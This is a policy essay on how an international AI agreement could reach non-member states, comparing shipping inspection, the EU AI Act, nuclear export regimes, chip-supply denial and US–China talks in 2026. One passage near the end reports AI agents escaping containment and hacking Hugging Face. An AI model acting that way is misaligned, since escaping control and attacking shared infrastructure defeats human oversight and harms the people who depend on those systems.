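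A new resolution could go further and require every state to license large training runs. The Council would first have to find that unlicensed training threatened peace. It would also need a measurable standard, such as a limit on computation, and inspectors who could act without an invitation. The US or China could veto the resolution. The Council is still far from this. In December 2025, four of its members issued a statement on AI that avoided any position on governance. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* attributes the statement's careful wording to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

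### Inspection in port

A state can set conditions for foreign ships that enter its ports, and it does not need the consent of the countries where they are registered. Several shipping conventions rely on this power to cover ships from countries that haven't joined. Members must give these ships "no more favourable treatment" than ships from member countries. Otherwise an owner could avoid the cost of complying with a safety convention by registering a ship in a country that had not ratified it.

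According to *Port State Control*, a guide from the UN's shipping agency (the IMO), an inspector starts with the ship's certificates and looks further only if there are clear grounds to doubt the ship's condition or the crew's competence. The port can hold an unsafe ship until its owner fixes the faults. A ship from a non-party may lack the right certificates, so the inspector has to judge whether it is about as safe as the convention requires.

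If only a few ports inspected ships, bad ships would go elsewhere, so neighbouring countries coordinate their inspections. There are nine regional systems, and the US Coast Guard runs its own. *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* describes one regional system, whose European and Canadian members promise to inspect every high-priority foreign ship that calls at their ports. Shared databases let each port see what others have found.

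The rule protects members' businesses as well as sailors. Lo Piccolo writes in *What is the “no more favourable treatment” clause*, a note for users of the Bahamas ship registry, that the rule is meant to ensure that ratifying countries' ships are not at a competitive disadvantage. The director of the Isle of Man registry told SuperyachtNews, in *No more favourable treatment*, that without the rule, countries could circumvent conventions all around the world. Registries that enforce the conventions benefit when their competitors are held to the same standard, but the point is sound, because an owner gains much less from registering a ship in a country that stayed out if the ship has to meet the standard anyway.

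Members of an AI agreement could likewise require the same tests for every model sold in their markets. Trager and colleagues proposed certifying whole countries, but testing each model would let a careful developer sell its products even if its home state had weak oversight. Members would need testers who could examine a model without relying on paperwork from the developer's government. They would also need a shared record of failures, so that a developer whose model failed in one country could not just submit the same model in another.

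The comparison with shipping holds only up to the inspection. A ship that passes inspection in Rotterdam is the same ship wherever it sails next, but an AI developer can sell a tested version to members and an untested version to everyone else. Someone abroad can then use the untested version to attack the members.

### The foreign reach of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written something like a port rule into its AI Act. The Act is EU law and creates no duties for foreign governments, but it does create them for foreign companies. Article 2 covers:

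- providers anywhere in the world that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market
- businesses and public bodies in the EU that use AI systems
- providers and users outside the EU, if the output of their AI system is used inside it.

An American company that sells a chatbot in France therefore has to follow the Act, and an Indian firm that uses AI to screen job applicants for a client in Germany may have to as well. Some foreign providers must also appoint a representative in the EU, so that regulators have someone to deal with.

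Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that complying can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and up to 17 per cent of development costs. But fines for the most serious breaches can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. A company that earned €1 billion a year in the EU and €9 billion elsewhere could face a fine of €700 million, or 70 per cent of its EU revenue. It might comply or leave the EU market. A company with no staff or property in the EU could also refuse to pay.

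Yew and colleagues look for ways companies could obey the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose. The Indian firm could have an employee read the AI's ranking and write the shortlist that goes to Germany, then argue that the client was using a person's judgement, not an AI system's output. A company could also pass the AI's output through ordinary software outside the EU before sending it on. According to the Act's introductory text, the rule on outputs is meant to prevent circumvention, so a court might reject both workarounds. The researchers concede that they have found little evidence of companies doing this yet, and they rely mainly on cases from other fields.

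The EU AI Act's exemptions may matter more. The Act doesn't apply to AI developed and used solely for scientific research, and Yew and colleagues suspect that companies will label commercial work as research. They compare this with Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in the whaling rules. The Act also exempts many open-source systems and relaxes some requirements for open-source general-purpose models, but not for those that pose systemic risk. A developer of a powerful open-weight model is still covered if it puts the model on the EU market, but a developer with no business in Europe has little reason to comply.

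The Act also applies only where there is a connection to the EU. It doesn't cover a Chinese or American laboratory that trains a dangerous model and keeps it for its own use, even if an accident there could harm Europeans. It excludes military AI too. An international agreement that applied its rules only at the point of sale would have the same gaps, however many members it had. Closing them would require the consent of the state where the laboratory is, or some control over the chips it needs.

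### Cooperating without joining

Some states will follow a regime's rules but can't or won't become members. ICCAT, the body that manages Atlantic tuna, can give such states the status of "cooperating non-member". A state with this status sends in its catch records, promises to respect the limits and explains how it will monitor its ships. It can attend meetings but not vote, and it may receive a quota of its own. ICCAT reviews the status every year and can withdraw it. The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995, which binds only its own parties, supports such arrangements by reserving access to the fish for states that join the regional body or apply its rules.

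Taiwan is the most important example. It has a large fishing fleet, but most governments don't recognise it as a state, so it could not join ICCAT as an ordinary member and has a lesser status. ICCAT still punished it in 2005, cutting its quota for Atlantic bigeye tuna by about 70 per cent for the following year over excessive catches and misreporting. Because it risked losing quota each year, Taiwan scrapped ships and tightened its monitoring, and ICCAT later raised the quota again.

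An AI agreement would probably need a similar status for Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. A UN treaty could not easily admit Taiwan, but an agreement that tracked chips without Taiwanese records would have a serious gap. Taiwan could supply those records and accept audits of its factories. In return, it would want a say in technical rules and a promise that members would treat its companies like their own.

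The Missile Technology Control Regime is a looser arrangement. Seven industrial countries founded it in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and it now has 35 members. Members follow common guidelines rather than a treaty. The guidelines include a strong presumption against exporting rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. A non-member can declare that it will follow the same guidelines and keep up with changes to the list of controlled items, as Estonia, Latvia and Kazakhstan have done. Such states get briefings and technical meetings but have no part in decisions.

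No inspectorate checks whether adherents keep their word, which proved a weakness with China. In 1992 China promised to observe the guidelines, and the US lifted sanctions it had imposed over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan. The following year the US imposed new sanctions after concluding that China had sent Pakistan more missile equipment. The promise gave the US a standard to hold China to, but the US had to rely on its own intelligence and sanctions to enforce it. China applied to join the regime in 2004, but the members have not admitted it.

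Following the rules without joining could suit a state that agreed with most of them but disliked the institution. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, note a precedent in finance, where many states outside the Financial Action Task Force adopt its standards because they think this serves their interests. The threat of its blacklist presumably helps too. Members of an AI agreement would have to publish their tests and thresholds so that other states could copy them. Checking the models these states released would be fairly easy, since any member could obtain a copy and run the tests. Checking for secret training runs would require access to data centres, and a state willing to grant that would have little reason to stay outside the agreement.

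### India's exemption

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is an informal group of countries that export nuclear materials and equipment. From 1992 its guidelines allowed major exports to a country outside the five recognised nuclear powers only if that country put all its nuclear facilities under international inspection. India could not do so without giving up its weapons. The group had 45 members in 2008 and acted by consensus. On 6 September that year, after heavy American lobbying, it exempted India from the requirement.

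India gained the right to buy uranium and reactors from abroad without disarming or joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return, it agreed to separate its civilian and military programmes and to put 14 of its 22 existing and planned power reactors under IAEA inspection. It also repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons, and agreed to follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export guidelines and not to spread the most sensitive technology.

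Supporters of the exemption argued that 34 years of isolation had not made India give up its bomb and would not do so now. India had exported little dangerous technology, and more of its reactors would be open to inspectors. Supporters also thought India would behave more responsibly once it had a stake in the rules. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, supported the deal.

Opponents replied that more than 180 countries had given up nuclear weapons partly in exchange for civilian technology, and India was now getting the technology while keeping the weapons. They also argued that foreign uranium for India's power stations would free its own scarce uranium for bombs. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, which worried that other countries would ask for the same terms, were among the last to give way.

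The ten-state example shows why the precedent matters. Suppose nine members fully restrain their developers and share a benefit worth 3. They offer the tenth state the same benefit if it accepts 40 per cent of the usual restraint.

| The tenth state | It gets | Each of the nine gets |
|---|---|---|
| Stays outside | 9 | 8.5 |
| Accepts the special deal | 11 | 8.9 |
| Joins fully | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The deal leaves everyone better off than if the tenth state stayed outside, but each of the nine would prefer the tenth state's terms to its own. If all ten got those terms, each would end up with only 5.6. An exemption is therefore worth granting only if the members can convincingly refuse to grant another.

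The suppliers have not granted another exemption so far. Pakistan wanted similar treatment and did not get it, though China agreed to build it two more reactors, claiming that an older contract covered them. India gained a good deal from the exemption. Its power reactors were short of fuel and ran at about 50 per cent of capacity in the year after the exemption, but at 79 per cent three years later. American companies had expected large orders but sold no reactors in the following decade, partly because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident.

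India also moved closer to the rest of the export control system. It joined the missile regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods in 2017, and the Australia Group on chemical and biological materials in 2018. It applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, but China has blocked its application. India has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that its arsenal grew from 60 or 70 warheads in early 2009 to about 180 in early 2025. Pakistan's arsenal also grew quickly without an exemption, so the imported uranium may not have made much difference. On balance, the deal led to better export controls and some inspection, but did not visibly limit India's weapons.

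A similar deal for the US or China might put their commercial AI laboratories under inspection and leave their military ones alone. In exchange, members could offer access to their markets and incident reports. It would be hard to keep the commercial and military sides apart. Inspectors can weigh the uranium that enters and leaves a reactor, so they may notice if some goes missing. But if a military laboratory copied a model's weights from an inspected company, the company would still have the originals and nothing would be missing. The deal would at least need rules about which data centres military projects could use, and the US and China are unlikely to want foreigners checking that.

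### Breadth against depth

All these arrangements are meant to cover more states without weakening the rules for members. A simpler way to widen an agreement is to require less of every member. In the ten-state example, four members with full restraint produce a total of 26 for the ten states. If all ten restrained their developers at a fraction s of full strength, the total would be 65s, which exceeds 26 only if s is above 0.4. A universal rule at half strength would therefore do more good than a strict agreement among four states.

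Weaker rules are also easier to sustain. At 40 per cent strength, a benefit worth 1 is enough to keep all ten states in, compared with 2.5 at full strength. A broad agreement can therefore get stuck with weak rules, because the reward that holds it together may be too small once members try to tighten them.

The Biological Weapons Convention has wide membership but weak rules. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the convention has no formal inspections and failed to detect a secret Soviet weapons programme, which defectors exposed. The US later rejected a proposed verification system, citing a threat to companies' secrets. But wide membership doesn't always mean weak rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, all subject to inspection. Inspection did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons while it was a member, but it gave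 the other members evidence for suspending some of Syria's rights.

How an agreement makes decisions can matter as much as its size. The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates to its control lists. In 2024 the US, Britain, Japan and other members instead used their national laws to impose similar controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment. Consensus lets strict founders stop lax newcomers from loosening an agreement, but it also lets a lax founder block any tightening.

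Consensus would be a particular problem for a limit on computation, which members would have to keep lowering. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If better methods accounted for the whole decline, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to 10²⁵ after two years and 10²⁴ after four to catch equally capable models. The limit could fall more slowly than that, because cheaper chips explain part of the decline. But a single veto could stop it from falling at all. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most developing parties can speed up cuts in gases the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every party. An AI agreement could use the same method to lower its limit.

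George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that states which want deep cooperation should start without the reluctant ones and admit them later. The founders can then set strict rules that newcomers have to accept. Ho and colleagues also think that a small group may have to deal with urgent risks first, but they warn that this can make it harder to enlist other countries later. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts several overlapping institutions with different memberships. Membership can then suit the problem, but dissatisfied states can also turn to another institution or set up a rival one.

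Starting with a small group makes most sense for rules that members can enforce in their own markets, such as tests before a model goes on sale. The founders can begin at once and learn which tests work. They should publish the terms for joining from the start, and they should not give each member a veto over newcomers, as the Budapest Convention does. They could also leave some rules open until the first large group of newcomers has arrived, which would partly address India's old complaint about treaties that others wrote.

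Starting with broad membership is better when every state has to act on its own territory and the first step is easy. A duty to outlaw the use of AI to make biological weapons fits this description, because one country without such a law could shelter people who threaten everyone. Governments could later add duties to secure dangerous models and report incidents. For that to work, the agreement would need majority voting on technical changes and help for poorer states from the beginning, since states can take a long time to act when nobody presses them, as happened with Resolution 1540.

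A cap on frontier training fits neither pattern well. It would need the US and China from the start, and it might not need many others until their developers came close to the limit. If the two agreed, they could ask the Security Council to extend the cap to every country. They would need seven more votes and no veto from Russia, Britain or France. The 178 UN members outside the Council would have no vote on a rule that kept them permanently behind, and many of them could repeat India's objection from 2004.

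## Whether a small group can manage without the rest

Persuading outsiders to join an AI agreement takes years and usually requires the members to give something up. Some people think much of this effort is unnecessary, because a coalition that controls the supply of AI chips can deny everyone else the means to build frontier models. Others think the US and China matter far more than any other states and should reach an agreement with each other first. Some sceptics expect AI capabilities to spread whatever governments sign, and would rather put the effort into defences.

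### Who makes the chips

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and very few companies can make them. MIRI's technical governance team relies heavily on this fact in its 2025 proposal to halt the development of superintelligence. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, in only a couple of plants. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the smallest features. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the specialized fast memory the chips need.

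Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the AI supply chain with that of nuclear technology. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. A few governments acting together could therefore decide who gets advanced chips.

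### The MIRI proposal

MIRI envisions a small but powerful coalition that would include the US, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands. The countries outside it depend on these members for chips. Members would stop work on superintelligence at home and try to prevent it everywhere else.

MIRI accepts that one reckless project outside the agreement could cancel out the caution of every member, and that a partial agreement slows the most responsible developers while the others race ahead. It also names other problems and offers answers to most of them.

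| Danger from a state outside | MIRI's answer |
|---|---|
| It trains a prohibited model | Deny it chips and chipmaking equipment, then escalate |
| It rents members' chips over the internet | Move members' chips into monitored data centres and check how customers use them |
| Members' researchers move there | Make it a crime to help banned research anywhere, and pay for safer jobs at home |
| A member hides its own work there | Interviews, resident auditors, protection for whistleblowers, inspections at 24 hours' notice |
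| Its companies undercut members' companies | Ban imports of their AI services |
| It finds ways to train with fewer chips | Lower the agreement's thresholds quickly |
| Small members can't afford to watch it | Large founding members do most of the early monitoring |

The ban on assistance would stop members' citizens and companies from funding, hosting, teaching, equipping or publishing prohibited research in any country, and a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. The agreement's technical body could tighten a threshold immediately, and the change would apply for 30 days unless the governing council objected. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, whereas the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice.

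Under MIRI's proposal, if an outsider or a member still moved towards superintelligence, the other members would start with sanctions, then use cyber operations against the project, and then seize, disable or, in extreme cases, destroy its hardware. Members would also offer supervised computing power and technical help to outsiders that joined.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would use the same supply chain to regulate frontier training rather than stop it. An International AI Agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. Trager and colleagues' certification scheme is similar but depends more on access to members' markets.

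Members would introduce the controls in stages. They would first give every advanced chip a unique number and enter it in a registry, then track chips from owner to owner and carry out random audits. Later they would add security features to the chips. An inspector who found 900 chips in a data centre that had registered 1,000 would know that 100 were missing, but not where they had gone.

Belfield also wants the US and its allies to run a joint project that would eventually absorb the other frontier developers. His plan leaves agreements with adversaries until the end, whereas MIRI's needs China near the beginning. His plan is easier to start. But a chip agreement without China gives China more reason to build its own supply chain, and it could then sell chips to other states without a certificate.

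### Smuggling, remote access and China's own chips

Chips have reached China despite American export controls. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips. In a newspaper column, *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) puts China's own production of AI computing power at about 4 per cent of America's, and reports that most of the computing power China uses comes from American chips that it has smuggled in or rents remotely. He gives no source for these figures. If they are roughly right, China still depends on foreign chips, and the controls have not stopped it from using them.

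Remote access should be the easier leak to close. A rented chip stays in a data centre that the authorities can visit, and the operator knows who is paying. A smuggled chip can go anywhere. How much damage smugglers do depends on how many chips a project needs. At 40 per cent of its top speed, an Nvidia H100 performs about 1.26 × 10²² operations in a year, so a project that can wait a year for its model needs

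number of chips = C ÷ (1.26 × 10²²),

where C is the number of operations in the training run.

| Training run | Operations | H100s needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1,600 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024, by Meta's own count) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3,000 |
| A much larger run | 10²⁷ | 79,000 |
| The largest run Belfield thought possible by 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 16 million |

Smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time. One shipment is enough to repeat GPT-4's training, but the run of 10²⁷ operations would take about thirty, and nobody could smuggle 16 million chips. Denial therefore works well as long as dangerous capabilities require enormous training runs. Belfield assumes they will, and concedes that his institutions would make much less sense if scaling stopped working or if better methods greatly reduced the computation needed.

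Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability. If it halved every year, the run that needs 79,000 chips today would need about 2,500 in five years, which is one shipment. If it fell tenfold every two years, the rate that Ho and colleagues cite for computing costs in general, the same drop would take three years. MIRI replies that research into better methods also needs chips, so an outsider with few of them would take many years to catch up. That is plausible if members stop publishing such research, but chip controls alone wouldn't be enough.

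MIRI also expects outsiders' chips to wear out. An outsider that starts with 10,000 chips and loses a tenth of them every year has about 5,900 left after five years. But if methods have improved at the slower of those two rates, the remaining chips can do what would have taken about 190,000 at the start. The coalition can count on wear to shrink outsiders' capacity only if progress in methods has nearly stopped.

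China is a separate case. MIRI thinks China is making slow progress in copying each step of the supply chain, while AI Frontiers expects the current monopolies to be temporary. If Chinese output really is 4 per cent of American output and doubled every year relative to it, China would catch up in less than five years. China's factories would strengthen the controls if it joined the coalition, but would eventually make them ineffective if it stayed out.

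### Using force against outsiders

The last step in MIRI's plan is to attack a prohibited project. Data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. Mahmood reports that Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex and considerably damaged Russia's AI programme. But Russia and Ukraine were already at war. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and training a large model is not an attack on another state.

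The acceptable risk of war depends on how dangerous the project seems. A government that considered superintelligence ten times as bad as the war it might start would accept a 5 per cent chance of that war to remove a risk of superintelligence greater than 0.5 per cent. The outsider, which presumably thinks its project is safe, would see an unprovoked attack, though both sides could be acting reasonably on their own beliefs.

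In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of MIRI compare four futures. They rate the risk of war as low under a halt, medium if governments continue to regulate lightly, and high if the US races for dominance or if countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage. But the halt they rate is coordinated worldwide. A halt that a few states enforce against the others looks more like their sabotage scenario.

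MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as good historical examples of how the world can deal with states that seek dangerous technology, but they aren't very encouraging. North Korea built a bomb despite sanctions. Years of sabotage delayed Iran's nuclear programme, but Israel and the US still bombed it in June 2025, and Iran may now leave the nuclear treaty. The world has lived with a nuclear-armed North Korea because other countries can deter it. But by MIRI's account, a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, so a similar failure rate would be far too high.

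Denial is most convincing against the many states that have few chips and no chip industry, most of which also have no frontier developer. It may delay China by several years, or by less if smuggling continues. A threat of force against a nuclear power is hard to believe.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

People who want the US and China to agree first can point out that the two countries hold about 90 per cent of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, and that two governments can agree more easily than 193. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that both called their countries' relationship the most important in the world.

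Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September. The official American record is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which uses "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI because Trump thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. According to the passages quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with another exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents.

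The US and Chinese governments both confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. Xi had urged safeguards to keep AI under human control. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

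On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue came with no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

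At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen a week later, Trump acknowledged that AI's risks needed careful management but said the US would resist measures that stifled AI development (IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026)). Xi again called for human control. Bessent announced afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

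The new US-China understanding on military AI could matter a good deal in a crisis, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. It would also be very hard to verify, because a software update can remove the human from a drone's decisions overnight.

The record so far suggests that the United States and China can talk without anyone else's help. It gives little reason to think they are close to limiting frontier AI, and Trump's refusals in September and November were fairly explicit. Mahmood adds that an accord signed at the White House on 29 September proposes safety controls and outside audits but doesn't legally bind its signatories. An American negotiator would therefore have few domestic rules to offer in exchange for Chinese ones.

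### Widening the lead before bargaining

Some American policymakers want to wait before making a deal with China. According to Mahmood, they cite estimates that American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead, and argue that the US should close the loopholes in its export controls and extend its lead to as much as two years. They expect that China would then accept a deal soon, because it would see that any later one would be even more lopsided.

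The historical part of the argument is that arms control has worked only between equals, or after the weaker side has decided that it can't win. The later American-Soviet and American-Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons set the same limits for both sides. But the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which had more than two parties, is an important exception. It let Japan keep three tons of battleships for every five that the US and Britain each had. Japan kept to the treaty for more than a decade, then gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. An unequal agreement is evidently possible, although the weaker party may not stay in it.

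Widening the lead would also take a long time. Suppose the US is nine months ahead and tighter controls cut China's speed to half of America's. The lead would then grow by six months a year and take two and a half years to reach 24 months. If China kept three quarters of America's speed, it would take five years. American developers would have to continue at full speed during that time, and might pass whatever capability the deal was supposed to prevent.

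It isn't clear that either side would then want a deal. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader that is far enough ahead stops offering concessions. To want a deal, China would also have to believe that it was losing. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought the US wanted the September summit because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. If both governments expect their position to improve with time, both will put off a deal.

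The argument has some force, because a government with nothing to fear from delay has little reason to make concessions, and chips are one of the few things China needs from the US. Washington might get more out of that need by offering now to relax some chip controls in return for inspections than by hoping for better terms in 2029.

### What other states could do to a two-power deal

If the US and China capped their own frontier models and did nothing about anyone else, other developers would eventually reach the same level. Mahmood puts Russia as much as four years behind the two leaders. A two-year cap would end well before Russia caught up, but a ten-year cap would need Russia's cooperation or a way to deny it chips.

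The middle powers, meaning countries with some AI capacity but much less than the US or China, could catch up sooner by working together. All the countries outside the leading pair hold about 10 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and the US holds 75 per cent. If five American companies divided the US share equally, each would have 15 per cent, so the countries outside the leading pair could in principle assemble two thirds as much computing power as one of these companies. But dozens of governments and companies own these countries' machines and use them for other things. The Uppsala researchers who want mid-sized economies to build frontier models together would have to persuade the owners to give up those uses.

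Middle powers have more immediate influence through the supply chain. The US and China couldn't deny chips to outsiders without help from the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, and each of the three could ask for a say in the rules. Washington could put heavy pressure on all of them, but they could still make enforcement slow and full of exceptions. Countries that host data centres could also weaken enforcement by not looking closely at what the centres' customers train.

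Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, doubts that middle powers can start anything themselves. He argues that their governments care less and know less about AI than the governments they would like to constrain, and that Washington or Beijing could read any proposal from them as a ploy to catch up. His best evidence is their mild reaction to America's plan to ration chips by country. He thinks India would have fought hard to stay out of the middle tier if it had understood what was at stake.

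Leicht seems to have written this in 2025, and part of it is out of date. In 2026 some twenty governments called for mandatory testing, and nine signed the Paris Declaration. Their awareness has grown faster than their influence, since neither document changed American policy. Leicht also thought that no country with serious AI ambitions would follow a Chinese initiative, for fear of losing access to American chips and models. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, but most of them already had little access to those chips and models.

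Middle powers could be more useful as helpers than as rivals. Leicht suggests that countries such as Switzerland, Qatar and India could offer neutral ground for negotiations. China and the United States might also accept inspectors from such countries more readily than inspectors from each other. A government that wanted this role would have to train data-centre auditors before anyone asked for them.

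The US and China could begin without the rest, and they might not need anyone else if the cap were brief. If it lasted longer than the other states needed to catch up, several more would have to join. Those states would have a strong incentive to evade a deal that kept them permanently behind and gave them nothing in return.

### The case against the nuclear model

AI Frontiers published the clearest short statement of the view that governments can't contain AI in this way. The article gives three reasons for thinking that people who want an IAEA for AI have chosen the wrong comparison.

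Nuclear technology has few uses, and one of them dominates international politics, whereas AI is useful almost everywhere. A bomb also requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which suppliers can withhold, but AI has no equivalent input. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them and competitors will learn to make them. Finally, even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

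The article describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, and says a cartel works only if its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. It presents export controls as a way to gain a limited amount of time. It argues that governments would do better to extend the bodies that already set standards for medicines, aircraft and telecommunications.

Belfield and AI Frontiers reach opposite conclusions about the same supply chain. Belfield is right that few companies make the chips, but it also matters how much computation a given AI capability requires. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a first bomb, and that amount falls only slowly as designers improve. By contrast, the computation needed for a given AI capability can fall by half in a year. Even if members controlled every chip factory in the world, the chips already outside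 the group could be enough to reach that capability.

The argument about gradual value is weaker. If a somewhat better model gives a country somewhat more power, then delaying a rival by a year is worth something even if the rival eventually catches up. With nuclear weapons, a delay loses most of its value on the day of the rival's first test. AI Frontiers also accepts that superintelligence, which it calls an ambiguous and unproven concept, might give its creator a lasting advantage. Nearly everyone who proposes a strict agreement is worried about that possibility.

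The disagreement about standards is smaller than it seems. AI Frontiers names the International Civil Aviation Organization as a good model, as did Trager and colleagues when they proposed certifying countries and restricting trade with uncertified ones. Both would have states agree on tests, but they differ over whether members should try to keep the technology from states that refuse.

### Waiting for the right crisis

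Leicht's doubts are mainly about politics. He thinks an agreement made before dangerous AI arrives is nearly impossible, partly because the US has little to gain from one and verification would expose secrets. Wilkinson and colleagues also give these two reasons.

Another obstacle is that governments keep changing their minds about what AI is, so a compromise that officials reach over copyright or jobs may collapse when their leaders start to see AI as a weapon. The EU's AI Act, for example, began as a technical law on a minor subject and almost failed when AI became politically important and ministers took over from their advisers.

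Leicht expects agreements to be narrow and to come after something has gone wrong. The trigger might be an AI-assisted cyberattack, a rogue group with a dangerous model, or a race that has become too expensive for the countries leading it. The 1922 naval treaty came about for the last of these reasons, as Britain could no longer afford the race and the US had little need for more ships. His other model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which dealt with one risk from one country. The US, China and Russia all supported it, but the US left three years later.

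He therefore wants experts to write short, separable proposals that leaders could adopt at short notice. This is good advice even for people who disagree with him, because a well-prepared clause on reporting incidents, for example, would fit into almost any agreement.

Events in 2026 fit Leicht's account fairly well. Mahmood describes AI agents escaping containment and hacking Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, and the heads of leading laboratories calling in September for slower development. The American and Chinese leaders agreed on an incident channel that month, a response that was narrow, as Leicht predicted, and also very small.

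Relying on a crisis works only if the crisis is bad enough to change governments' minds and mild enough to leave time to act. A large cyberattack might qualify. Publishing the weights of a model that helps people make biological weapons might not, because nobody could withdraw the weights afterwards. An escaped superintelligence would not qualify if MIRI is right about superintelligence.

### What delay could buy

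If capabilities will spread anyway, an agreement's value lies in the time it gives defenders and depends on how fast they can use it. Suppose a flaw is discovered in common software, and the share of computers without the repair halves every two months. If attackers get a model that can exploit the flaw after one month, 71 per cent of computers are still exposed. If they get it after five months, about as long as the head start that Anthropic's restraint gave defenders in 2026, 18 per cent are still exposed. After a year, under 2 per cent are.

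So even a short delay is valuable against cyberattacks, and a small group can provide it without anyone else's consent. Defence against disease is slower. In 2020 it took about eleven months to get from the genetic sequence of the coronavirus to an authorised vaccine, and that was a record. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about investing heavily in defensive technology, because they think biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against. A three-month delay would do little to help defend against them, but with several years governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment.

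Protection against a loss of control might have to last even longer. Barnett and Scher say it could take decades of research to learn how to resume development safely. If they are right, five years of chip denial would be useful but nowhere near enough.

Delay also has drawbacks. A cap on frontier models would also cap the models that defenders use, including successors to Claude Mythos Preview. Patients would wait longer for new medicines. Governments may also waste the extra time, since a hospital that hasn't updated its computers in five years might not do so if a treaty gives it another year.

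Adaptation needs no treaty and protects a country from outsiders, cheating members and criminals, so it is worth doing under any of the three approaches. It is enough on its own only if a prepared society can survive the worst dangers.

### Facts that would decide between them

Much of this dispute depends on things that nobody knows yet but that researchers or governments could find out.

| Question | An answer that favours a chip coalition | An answer that favours something else |
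|---|---|---|
| How fast does the computation needed for a dangerous capability fall? | By half in five years | By half in one year: adaptation |
| How many advanced chips can China make by itself? | Few, for a decade | Nearly as many as it needs: a deal with China |
| What is the smallest secret data centre that intelligence agencies can reliably find? | One with a few thousand chips | Only one with 100,000: adaptation |
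| Will either leading power limit its own developers? | Both will, and they will enforce it on others | Both will, but only between themselves: a two-power deal. Neither will: adaptation |
| Can defenders keep up? | Not without years of warning | Usually within months: adaptation |

The first question is probably the most important, and researchers can work on it now by measuring how much computation successive models need to pass the same hacking or biology test. A chip registry like the one Belfield proposes would help with the next two, even if nobody used it to deny anyone chips. The evidence on defence is better for software than for biology. For biology, governments could run exercises to measure how long they take to detect and respond to an outbreak.

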